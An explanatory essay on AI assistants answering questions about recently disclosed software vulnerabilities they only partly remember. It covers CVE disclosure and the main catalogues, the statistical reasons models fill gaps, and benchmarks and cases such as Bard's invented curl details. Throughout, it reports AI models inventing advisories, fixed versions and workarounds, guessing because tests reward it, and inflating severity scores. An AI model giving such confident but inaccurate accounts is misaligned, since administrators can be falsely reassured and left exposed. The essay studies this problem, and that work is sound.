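# Should an AI assistant discuss publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities that it only partly remembers?

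## What "publicly disclosed" and "half remembered" mean

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's files or taking over a server. Vendors and researchers publish tens of thousands of them a year so that the people who run the software can fix it. Many of those people now ask AI assistants like ChatGPT or Claude for help. These assistants run on language models trained on a very large body of text that stops at a certain date, called the training cutoff. Unless the model can search the web, it answers from what it retained of that text. A vulnerability published years before the cutoff may appear in thousands of training documents, while one published a few weeks before may appear in only a handful. The model can then end up with the product's name, a rough idea of the problem and a version number that may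 be wrong.

The assistant can then decline to discuss the vulnerability, share what it remembers and note the gaps, or give a complete answer with some details guessed. Choosing among these requires being clear about what is public and what the assistant is missing.

This situation is common. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that the main public catalogue had added over 67,000 entries for 2026 by mid-September. In *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, O'Flaherty (2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year and attributes the volume to AI-assisted research. At the average rate up to September, roughly 11,000 entries appear every six weeks, so a model finishes its training with about that many flaws people had barely begun to write about.

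### How a flaw becomes public

Whoever finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor first, then keeps it from the public for a while so that the vendor can prepare a fix. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The length of the embargo depends on the finder's disclosure policy. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list an embargo period among the common elements of such policies but do not impose a policy.

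While a flaw is still private, somebody often reserves a CVE identifier for it, the catalogue number that everyone will later use to refer to it (CVE-2021-44228, for example). Most of the organisations that may assign these numbers are vendors, and the rest include open source projects, research groups and national response teams. The public entry for a reserved number shows the word RESERVED and no description. It normally omits the holder's name too, because the rules advise the programme's secretariat against revealing it before publication unless the number is already public. Some reserved numbers are never used, and the organisation holding them must then reject them. The year in a number may be the year of reservation, of disclosure or of publication.

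The advisory and the patch come next. The advisory is a notice, usually from the vendor, of which versions have the flaw and how to fix it. It may also give a workaround. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes workarounds as manual changes that protect a system until the vendor releases a formal patch. From this point on, the flaw is publicly disclosed in the sense that matters for an assistant.

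The catalogue entry, or CVE record, should follow within 24 hours of disclosure and must follow within 72. Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must name at least one product and give the type or cause of the flaw, or note that it is still undetermined. A record should also list the fixed versions but doesn't have to, so the version number an administrator most needs may appear only in the vendor's notice.

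Sometimes an advisory uses a CVE identifier while the official record is still empty. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, calls such identifiers "Reserved But Public" and has a form for complaints about them, *RBP Reporting*. MITRE's *Why is a CVE entry marked as RESERVED* (2017) traced the problem, in many cases, to requesters who had never sent in the details. The label RESERVED is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is still secret.

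After the advisory, researchers and security firms may publish a technical analysis that explains where the programming error is and why it has the effect it does. A good analysis also describes the traces an attack leaves in a system's logs. Readers who could previously learn only which version to update to can now learn in outline how the attack works.

A proof of concept goes further by publicly demonstrating, usually in code, that someone can exploit the flaw. According to CISA, a public proof of concept can make attacks more likely but does not show that any have happened or will happen. The last stage is known exploitation, meaning there is reliable evidence that an attacker has run malicious code against somebody's system without permission. This includes failed attempts, even those against decoy machines set up to attract attackers, but not scanning for vulnerable systems or security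 research.

Many flaws never get past the advisory stage, and attackers exploit some before the vendor knows about them. The stages can also follow each other quickly. The project behind Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, disclosed CVE-2026-111497 on 21 October 2026 and released fixes the same day. The flaw can let an attacker corrupt a server's memory and potentially run malicious code. *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026) reports that by 6 November CISA had confirmed active exploitation and given federal civilian agencies until 10 November to patch. A model with a training cutoff at the end of October could have learned of the advisory and the fix, but not of the confirmed attacks.

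### Who keeps the catalogues

Three public catalogues matter here, and all three changed in 2026.

The CVE Program, which CISA funds and MITRE operates, assigns the identifiers and publishes the records. The contract nearly lapsed in 2025, and Congress has since considered giving the arrangement a firmer legal basis. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a planned addition to the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning against rules that would limit the programme's ability to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In September, CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era" of better records. The experts Starks interviewed liked the aim but doubted parts of the plan. One of them, Tom Alrich, complained that a large and growing share of new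 records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software, which makes it harder for automatic tools to identify which machines have the flaw.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies published CVE records and adds severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST calls this enrichment. It aimed to enrich every record until 15 April 2026, when it dropped that goal after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. NIST now enriches only records that meet certain criteria, such as those for flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). It moved the unenriched backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer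 routinely adds its own severity score. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the database (Edwards, 2026).

CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV. It adds a flaw if the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and owners can take a clear action to address it. The list is short, with 1,814 entries in early December 2026 according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, but its growth has sped up. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions up to 27 November, against 224 in 2025.

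Being on the list affects how urgently federal agencies must patch a flaw. In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that makes them rank their patching by whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that for the most dangerous combinations, agencies have three days to patch and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

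Because the NVD has cut back, there is now less text in a standard format about an ordinary new flaw. Much of what a model could learn about the flaw is in the vendor's advisory and what other people wrote about it.

### The half-remembered flaw and three cases that resemble it

A half-remembered flaw is a real, public flaw of which the model holds some facts and lacks or confuses others. Lacking a fact and confusing it are different troubles. A model with no trace of a workaround has at least a chance of coming up empty when someone asks for it. A model that has absorbed the wrong version number will produce that number as fluently as it would the right one. (Models often fill the empty places too, for reasons that lie in how developers train and test them.)

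When a flaw was disclosed after the training cutoff, the model may know the product well but has no facts about the flaw, and the accurate reply is to say so. A model can also half remember one detail of a flaw while another detail falls past the cutoff, because records keep changing. Under the CVE Program's rules, the responsible organisation should update a record when a fix becomes available and should correct material errors. It may also split one identifier into several, or merge several into one. If a vendor discloses a flaw in the month before the cutoff and corrects the list of affected versions in the month after, a model could recall the original advisory perfectly and still give a wrong answer.

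A reserved identifier normally has no public details to remember, so any specific description an assistant gives of it is invented, even if it sounds plausible. The exceptions are "Reserved But Public" cases, where an advisory exists but the record hasn't been updated. An identifier that was reserved at the assistant's training cutoff may also have a full record by the time the user asks.

A user may also ask about an identifier that does not exist, having mistyped it or copied it from a bad source, possibly another assistant's invented answer. The number's format gives little help, since CVE-2026-111497 looks as genuine as the same number with two digits swapped. Rejected identifiers are a similar case. They were assigned but turned out to be duplicates, mistakes or withdrawn requests. NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains that they stay on the CVE List so that users can see they are invalid.

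A model working from memory can't tell the three lookalikes apart, because for each it has only a number and no facts. A search of the CVE List generally distinguishes them within seconds, since it returns a published record, the word RESERVED, the word REJECTED with a reason, or no entry. A half-remembered flaw is harder to handle because the model does remember something about it, so both "I know nothing about this" and a complete, confident answer would be untrue.

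### What people ask

Different questions about a public flaw require different facts, so no one can answer some of them until later in the disclosure process.

- **What is it?** The product, the class of flaw and the severity are enough. An advisory normally covers this.
- **Am I affected?** This needs the exact range of vulnerable versions, and sometimes the settings under which the flaw matters.
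- **How do I fix it?** The user wants the fixed version or, if updating has to wait, the workaround.
- **How do I detect an attack?** The answer depends on the traces an attack leaves, which often become public only with a technical analysis.
- **How does the attack work in outline?** This also draws on technical analysis, at the level of cause and effect.
- **Write me an exploit.** This is a request for working code, the sort of thing that becomes public with a proof of concept, if it does at all.

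The first four questions come mostly from administrators. The fifth comes from many kinds of people, including students, journalists, people deciding how urgently to patch, and occasionally attackers. Even the sixth has legitimate uses, since companies hire testers to attack their own systems. People also move between questions within a conversation, and a model can be reliable on "what is it?" but very unreliable on "am I affected?" for the same flaw.

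### An invented example: Larkfile

Larkfile and the assistant in this example are fictitious. Larkfile is a file-transfer server, which companies use to exchange large documents with clients. Six weeks before the assistant's training cutoff, Larkfile's vendor disclosed an authentication bypass, a flaw that lets someone get in without a valid login. The user who writes to the assistant runs version 4.2.

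| | The truth | What the model has |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Larkfile, a file-transfer server | The same |
| Class of flaw | Authentication bypass | The same |
| Fixed version | 4.3 | A leaning towards 4.1 |
| Workaround | One exists, in the vendor's advisory | Nothing |

"Leaning" here means that if many users asked the question separately, the model would answer 4.1 more often than any other version, but with low confidence. The wording of a single answer may not reveal this.

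The assistant can correctly and usefully explain what the Larkfile flaw is. But it leans towards 4.1 as the version that fixed the flaw, when the fix actually arrived in 4.3. If a user asks "I'm on 4.2, am I affected?", it may say the server is safe when it is still vulnerable. If it advises "update to 4.1 or later", the same user will conclude that they have already fixed the flaw. And if the user can't take the server down before the weekend and asks for a stopgap, the assistant can only draw on a general idea of what stopgaps for file-transfer servers tend to look like.

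## What a model retains about a recent flaw, and why it fills the gaps

The assistant in the Larkfile example recalled the product and the class of flaw correctly, leaned towards the wrong version, and recalled nothing about the workaround. This is roughly what to expect, given how models learn and how people write about new flaws.

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge body of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more likely. The model learns about flaws through these small adjustments, not by building a table with a row for each flaw. Every passage that gives 4.3 as the fixed version makes the model slightly more likely to produce 4.3, but a handful of passages may not raise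 that likelihood much.

### Why the memory comes in fragments

Suppose the training data contain eight documents about the Larkfile flaw: the vendor's advisory, the CVE record, four news stories and two forum threads. All eight name the product, and seven mention that attackers can get in without a login. Only the advisory and one news story give the fixed version, and only the advisory describes the workaround, so the model gets much less training on those details than on the product name. The data may also include hundreds of pages telling people to update to 4.1 to fix an older Larkfile flaw. Those pages would be enough to make the model lean toward giving 4.1 as the fix for the newer flaw.

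Some of what the model reads about a new flaw also goes out of date. Advisories list the wrong versions, and "no known exploitation" stops being true. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of this in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*. They gave three small, older models public descriptions of 384 real flaws and asked them to judge how urgent each one was, using questions such as whether anyone was exploiting it. Half the flaws predated all three training cutoffs and half came after them. The models did slightly worse on the older flaws, even though they had already read about them, averaging 0.39 out of 1 compared with 0.44 on the newer ones.

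Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that interim reports in the training data interfere with the model's reading of the description it is given. The gap is small and not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.075), and the two halves may also differ in ways unrelated to memory. Still, the explanation is at least plausible, because the improvement was most consistent on the question about exploitation, where a first report is especially likely to become outdated.

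A model can also learn about a flaw that never existed. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* describes a newly created repository on the code-sharing site GitHub that published a batch of advisories about SQLite, a widely used database program. One of them became CVE-2026-51302, with a severity of 10.0 out of 10, and the National Vulnerability Database flagged it as critical. Researchers later concluded that this flaw and at least five others from the same source were not real. A detection tool rated the advisories as very likely written by a language model. If a model's training data ended after the critical rating but before the correction, the model could wrongly describe the flaw as real and critical, as the vulnerability database once did.

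Flaws also look alike, which makes their details easy to confuse. Two sample records in *CTIBench*, Stanford AIMS Lab's set of security questions for testing models, describe flaws in different components with different effects, but both use the same sentence pattern and end in a patch number that starts with ALPS07. Another record is for a flaw in the database CrateDB, which the vendor fixed in versions 5.3.9, 5.4.8, 5.5.4 and 5.6.1, one for each line of releases it still maintained. A model that retains only the first version number might wrongly tell somebody on 5.5.2 that they already have the fix.

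CVE identifiers are even harder for a model to remember, because the digits after the year carry no meaning that could help it tell them apart. In *OmniVul*, Kandalam, Duong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on 200 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When given a flaw and asked for its CVE identifier, the models were right only 50 to 61% of the time, even with web search.

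### The bound on facts seen once

This explains why a model has gaps and mix-ups, but not why it fills a gap when it could say that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason, with a proof.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares producing a correct answer with judging whether a proposed answer is valid. Producing is at least as hard as judging, because a model that produces only valid answers must in effect be rejecting all the invalid ones. The paper shows that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a judge, misclassifies answers. The judge is a simple rule that accepts an answer if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the training data contain no trace of a fact, the judge can only guess and is wrong about half the time. Doubling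 that gives an error rate of about one, so nearly every specific answer the model generates about that fact will be wrong.

Nobody can count the facts a dataset leaves out, but an old method due to Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing. It relies on the idea that if many things have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. For example, in a sample of ten statements about which version fixed which flaw, four might concern flaw A, three flaw B, and one each flaws C, D and E. Three of the ten statements are about a flaw that appears only once, so Turing's estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about a flaw not yet in the sample is three in ten.

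Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. They then prove that, with at least 99% probability, a model's error rate satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \geq \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The second term accounts for lucky guesses and the third for random variation in the sample.

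Suppose a model is trained on a million statements about fixed versions, and 200,000 of them concern flaws that appear only once. The singleton rate is 20%. If each flaw has 50 plausible wrong versions and the model is perfectly calibrated, the second term is 4% and the third about 11.8%. Subtracting both from 20% leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of only about 4.2%. With a hundred million examples in the same proportions, the third term shrinks to about 1.5% and the guaranteed minimum rises to 14.5%. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result this way: if 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. That is a fair rule of thumb for very large datasets with many possible wrong answers, but the proof guarantees much less at the scale of one specialised topic. They also prove an upper bound, which shows that some well-calibrated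 model in the million-statement example would make errors at most about 21% of the time.

The errors behind the bound fall on facts that the model never saw. The once-seen facts only indicate how many of those there are, so the bound would hold even if the model memorised every once-seen fact. For a half-remembered flaw, it helps to consider each fact separately. The Larkfile flaw may appear in eight documents, but if the developer's filters dropped the vendor's advisory, the workaround appears in none. The model is then as likely to get the workaround wrong as it would be for a flaw it has never encountered.

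The model still answers because pretraining tends to push $\delta$ toward zero. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training data badly, and pretraining rewards imitation. People who write about a security flaw almost always state the fixed version, and people who don't know it mostly don't write. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is not close to zero, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. The model learns to answer a question about a fixed version with a version number.

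The theorem assumes facts without any pattern, like birthdays, but fixed versions have some pattern. The fix usually arrives just after the last vulnerable release, so a model that knows the product's release history will sometimes guess right. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat errors from their data, which would push the real error rate up. Even the official catalogues contain errors, as cases like CVE-2026-51302 show.

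Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not model questions or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that one form of that earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training data are large compared with the number of plausible statements they leave out, unless one makes a further assumption about how probable the various facts are. The link between missing facts and errors still holds, but its strength depends on assumptions that nobody has checked for vulnerability data.

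### Why later training leaves the habit in place

The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, and the theorem doesn't rule out teaching it to decline at that stage. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and responds "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates.

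Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers compare them on tests that reward it. Suppose a model's probabilities for the Larkfile fix are 30% for version 4.1, 15% for 4.3, and small amounts for a dozen others. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, answering "4.1" earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average however unsure the model is. The same scoring favours specific answers, because "some version after 4.0" also earns nothing. A test that subtracts points for wrong answers can make "I don't know" the better choice. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

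It is hard to say how much of what today's assistants make up comes from this incentive and how much is left over from pretraining. The argument about test scores is sound reasoning about incentives, but it doesn't measure their effect on any particular model.

### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

Assistants sometimes decline to answer, so something inside them must respond to a lack of knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of the mechanism. They studied Google's small Gemma 2 models, whose weights anyone can download, and repeated the main findings on Meta's Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, some of which people can interpret.

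"Do I Know This Entity?" tested language models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. The paper found internal signals that were active for known entities and silent for unknown ones, and others that did the reverse. The best of them worked across all four kinds of entity. One signal is active on "Michael Jordan", and a different one on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". On 283 song titles released after the training cutoff, the "unknown" signals were active more often and the "known" signals less often, as expected.

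To check that these signals affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed them by hand while the chat version of Gemma 2 answered 100 questions about unknown entities. When they turned up the "unknown" signal, the smaller model declined almost every time, and it even declined to answer about a famous player. When they removed that signal, the model declined far less often than normal. Turning up the "known" signal had a smaller effect, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to answer about. The "unknown" signal seems to work partly by weakening the components that normally fetch facts about the entity.

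For half-remembered flaws, this implies that the signal responds to the name, while the user is asking about a detail. A well-known product could trigger the "known" signal and suppress "I don't know" even though the model has no information about the workaround. This would explain the Larkfile assistant's behaviour, since it recognises Larkfile.

But this is an inference that Ferrando and colleagues did not test. Their data included no vulnerabilities, and they discarded every entity about which a model got exactly one fact right, the closest thing they had to a half-remembered flaw. They have strong evidence, at least for the small model, that an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal. The evidence that a familiar name suppresses one is weaker, and the effects were smaller in the larger models they tried. They also found other signals that seem to reflect uncertainty and help predict wrong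 answers, so a model may contain some information that a detail is unreliable even when its wording gives no hint of it.

### What models wrote when researchers gave them an identifier

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on real vulnerabilities. The researchers picked 100 real CVE identifiers at random from GitHub's advisory database and used a script to make up 100 more in the same format, none of which appeared in the National Vulnerability Database. Between April and June 2024, they entered each identifier into ChatGPT and asked for an advisory with the flaw's title, affected product and version, severity, type, publication date and description.

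ChatGPT produced a plausible advisory for 96 of the 100 real identifiers and 97 of the 100 randomly generated fake ones. The researchers compared the advisories for the real identifiers with the true text and judged 95 totally different, 3 quite different and 2 somewhat different. ChatGPT therefore wrote about real flaws in much the same way as it wrote about fake identifiers. When the researchers asked it directly whether the fake identifiers were real, it did not identify any as fake.

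They also ran the task in reverse, giving ChatGPT the text of an advisory and asking for the identifier. With real advisories, it was right 94 times out of 100. With the advisories it had written for real identifiers, it returned the original identifier once. With the advisories it had written for fake identifiers, 10 of the 100 identifiers it returned belonged to real flaws that had nothing to do with the text.

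The 94% result suggests that ChatGPT held information about most of these flaws but could not retrieve it from the CVE number alone, which lacks the product name, flaw type and distinctive wording that a description provides. If that is right, a user who writes "the login bypass in Larkfile" will do better than one who pastes in the CVE number, even though the number looks more precise. The OmniVul result is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because kernel flaws resemble each other so much that even a description often isn't enough.

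There are good reasons not to read the study as a measure of how often ChatGPT invents things in ordinary use. One evaluator did all the classification. "Reliable", the label behind the 96% and 97%, meant only that somebody could believe the advisory was real, so those figures measure plausibility rather than accuracy. A few of the "fake" identifiers may have been reserved ones, since the database the researchers checked lists only published records. The biggest problem is that the prompt ended by telling ChatGPT to return only the labels, so it could not answer "I don't recognise this identifier" without breaking the format. Abdullah and colleagues also found that the answers changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt.

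*SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) got very different results the same year by letting models say they didn't know. It tested seven models on 466 true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities published in 2024, after all the models' training cutoffs. The models could answer true, false, or "X" for not knowing, and only "X" counted as correct. ChatGPT-4 chose "X" 87.9% of the time, Gemini-Pro 86.7%, and ChatGPT-3.5 only 8.4%. The larger Llama 3 model chose it about half as often as the smaller one (27.1% versus 56.4%), although it did better on most of the test's other knowledge questions. When models didn't choose "X", they mostly answered "true".

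In 2024, some models could already recognise that they knew nothing about a flaw, if the question gave them an easy way to say so. But a true-or-false statement is an easier test than a request for a whole advisory. These flaws also came entirely after the training cutoff, which makes them easier to recognise as unknown than a flaw the model has read a little about.

*HalluCVE*, a benchmark published in 2026, covers both sides of the cutoff. It uses 1,000 CVE entries from 2022 to 2026 and five models, and it scores each model on a Hallucination Index that combines four checks:

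- **Entailment.** A language tool judges whether the model's text follows logically from a reference text or contradicts it.
- **Lexical alignment.** A comparison of wording tests whether the facts in the answer match the reference, so a wrong product name would count against it.
- **Self-reflection.** A language model acts as a judge of the answer.
- **Divergence between models.** If five models give five different accounts of one flaw, most of them must be making something up.

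The models' average scores ranged from 0.480 to 0.820 on an index that mixes measures of different things, so a score of 0.480 does not mean that 48% of a model's statements were false. Each check also has a weakness. A correct answer in unusual words can lose points on lexical alignment. The divergence check will miss an error that all five models share, such as a wrong version number they all learned from the same faulty first advisory.

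The result for flaws after the cutoff is easier to interpret. The models should have declined to answer, but they invented details in up to 100% of cases, often with high confidence. That is close to what Abdullah and colleagues saw two years earlier and far from ChatGPT-4's 87.9% on the true-or-false test. The format of the question probably explains much of the difference, because a model asked to describe a flaw has to depart from the requested form to decline, while the true-or-false test let it answer "X".

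### How often current models invent and abstain

The best figures for the newest models come from a test of general knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers in six fields, including software engineering. The models have no search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it.

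Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of incorrect answers among the questions that the model did not get right, rather than among all questions. In their first results, in November 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. When it didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one about four times in five and seldom admitted that it didn't know.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model got about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% were partial answers or refusals. The same calculation works for earlier 2026 models on the older edition.

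| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Incorrect, as a share of everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026, harder edition) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

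The column of incorrect answers shows that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about one question in eight incorrectly, compared with one in two for GPT-5 a year earlier. Most of that improvement comes from retaining more facts. Claude Fable 5.2 declined or gave a partial answer on no more of the questions than Fable 5.1 did. When it lacked the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time, despite instructions to answer only when confident, which ordinary users rarely give.

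Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, almost always declines to answer when it doesn't know. Its hallucination rate of 4% is the lowest in the current edition. A low rate alone doesn't prove that a model is a good assistant, since a model that declined every question would score zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes third at 8%. But Gemini 4 Carbon's result does show that developers can largely stop a model from guessing, as Kalai and colleagues predicted.

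These numbers are an imperfect guide to recent vulnerabilities. The questions resemble "which version fixed this flaw?" because they ask for an exact number, name or date, but most are about older facts. Fewer than 2% of the original questions were about something that first became public in 2025, so the test covers almost no facts from the last weeks before a cutoff. No one has yet published a comparable figure for current frontier models on flaws disclosed in those weeks. The rate for such flaws is probably worse than the table suggests, because little text exists about each one and much of it later changes.

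The older finding that ChatGPT could not tell a real identifier from a random one came from a model more than two years old and a prompt that left it no room to express doubt, so it should not be taken as a description of assistants in December 2026. The tendency to invent details persists, however. HalluCVE found it with entries as recent as 2026, and the table shows it in the leading model on general knowledge. The biggest change is that models now differ more from one another. An administrator who asks about the Larkfile workaround might get "I don't have that" from one leading assistant and a confident, invented configuration change from another. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict how often it made things up.

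## What happens when people act on invented details

The harm from an invented detail depends on which detail is wrong, and even more on whether the error reassures or alarms the user. An administrator who asks for the Larkfile workaround and gets an invented configuration change will probably apply it and move on to other work, leaving the server open to attackers with no visible sign that anything is wrong. If the assistant had instead invented a danger, the same administrator would have wasted an evening.

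Most kinds of error can go either way, as these made-up answers about Larkfile show. (The flaw affects version 4.2, and the fix came in 4.3.)

| Invented detail | An answer that leaves a server exposed | An answer that wastes effort |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | "4.2 is not affected" | "4.3 is still affected" |
| Fix | "Change this setting", when the setting does nothing | "Update to 4.9", when there is no 4.9 |
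| Severity | "Minor, it can wait a month" | "Critical", about a trivial bug |
| Existence | "That CVE number is a mistake", about the real flaw | "There is a second flaw", when nobody has found one |
| Test for exposure | A test that a vulnerable server passes | A test that a patched server fails |

A wrong fix can create the problem it is meant to solve. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free data-transfer program included in many other applications. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reviews 45 supposed vulnerabilities that an AI scanning service run by Anthropic reported to the project in November. One report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

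The same batch shows how hard it is to judge severity. The maintainers confirmed only five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They also downgraded the one finding that the service had rated medium. Part of the disagreement is about standards, since curl has been raising its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. *AI in Vulnerability Discovery* (Cashdollar and Lefton, 2026) describes an error that differing standards don't explain. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gave a score of 9.8 out of 10 to a flaw in a device's built-in software that nobody could exploit. These models were looking for new flaws rather than recalling public ones, but an inflated score does the same damage in both tasks, because administrators patch in order of urgency and will take longer to reach a real flaw.

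People who act on an invented identifier search for something that doesn't exist. *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*, a blog post by a longtime critic of the CVE system, collects examples from automated security feeds on Twitter. It describes one feed that announced a serious flaw in Apache's web server under a bogus CVE number, and another that got both the number and the vendor wrong. The blogger doesn't know whether any defenders acted on these posts. Someone who looked up the Apache number would have found nothing useful, and might have dismissed the next warning too.

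### Why false reassurance costs more

People who act on a false alarm tend to discover the mistake. Someone told to update Larkfile will open the vendor's download page, where they can see which versions exist and what each one fixed, but someone wrongly told they are safe has no reason to check.

The two mistakes also waste different amounts of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that updating Larkfile takes two hours, that recovering from a break-in takes 400, and that an exposed server has a 10% chance of a break-in before its owner discovers the mistake. Staying exposed then wastes 40 hours on average, twenty times as much as an unnecessary update. On these numbers, updating is worthwhile whenever the chance of being vulnerable is above 5%, so an assistant's "you are safe" is only worth acting on if it is right at least 95% of the time. The Larkfile model, which gave 4.1 a probability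 of about 30%, is far below that.

The threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary update that shuts down a hospital's systems for a day does far more harm than one that takes two hours. For an ordinary server with a serious flaw, though, missing a needed update is so much worse than installing an unnecessary one that the exact figures rarely matter.

### The curl report of October 2023

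In early October 2023 the curl project warned its users that a fix for a serious security problem was coming. wolfSSL's *Severity HIGH security problem to be announced with curl 8.4.0* gave the identifier CVE-2023-38545, the severity, the version that would contain the fix and the release date of 11 October. The project deliberately withheld the range of affected versions because that would have helped people locate the problem in the code.

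The day before the release, a user called shelldoit filed a report marked critical on HackerOne, where curl received its security reports. In the report, *Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet* (2023), shelldoit explained that the details had come from Bard, then Google's chatbot. Bard had supplied a cause, the code change that fixed it, that change's identifying number and the name of the programmer responsible. Shelldoit believed the secret had leaked, said the information made it easy to write an exploit, and asked the project to remove it from the internet at once.

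No details of the curl flaw had leaked. Stenberg (2024) recalls in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that Bard's text mixed facts from older curl issues into something with no connection to reality. The text attributed the flaw to an integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space set aside for it. The real advisory, posted on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2023), describes a heap-based buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The flaw affected curl versions 7.69.0 to 8.3.0.

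Bard did get the fixed version right, which curl had already announced. A reader who checked the version number against the announcement would have found that it matched, and might then have trusted the invented parts too. But the fixed version was also the detail administrators needed most. Anyone who updated to 8.4.0 on Bard's advice would have been protected, even though the cause it described was fictional. At worst, people with copies older than 7.69.0 would have updated for a flaw they didn't have.

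The report did little damage, mostly because shelldoit named the chatbot. Stenberg recognised what had happened and closed the report without spending much time on it. An administrator would have found it harder to tell that the details were invented, since on 10 October only the few people who already knew the secret details could check Bard's account.

### What invented reports did to curl's bug bounty

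False reports took longer to dismiss when they were better written. On the morning of 28 December 2023, another user reported a buffer overflow in curl. The report was in good English, included a proposed fix, and came from an account with a decent reputation. Stenberg read the code three times in the first nineteen minutes without finding the problem. He asked the reporter where the overflow was, got more invented details in reply, and closed the case that afternoon. He suspected the reporter had used a language model but couldn't be certain.

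At that point curl ran a bug bounty, which pays people who report real vulnerabilities. Of the 415 reports it had received, 64 described confirmed vulnerabilities and 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds described neither, but most had been easy to spot. During 2025 junk reports increased so much that the project decided to stop paying rewards. *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg's announcement in January 2026, credits the programme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. The invented reports took up the maintainers' time and also ended a programme that had been finding real flaws.

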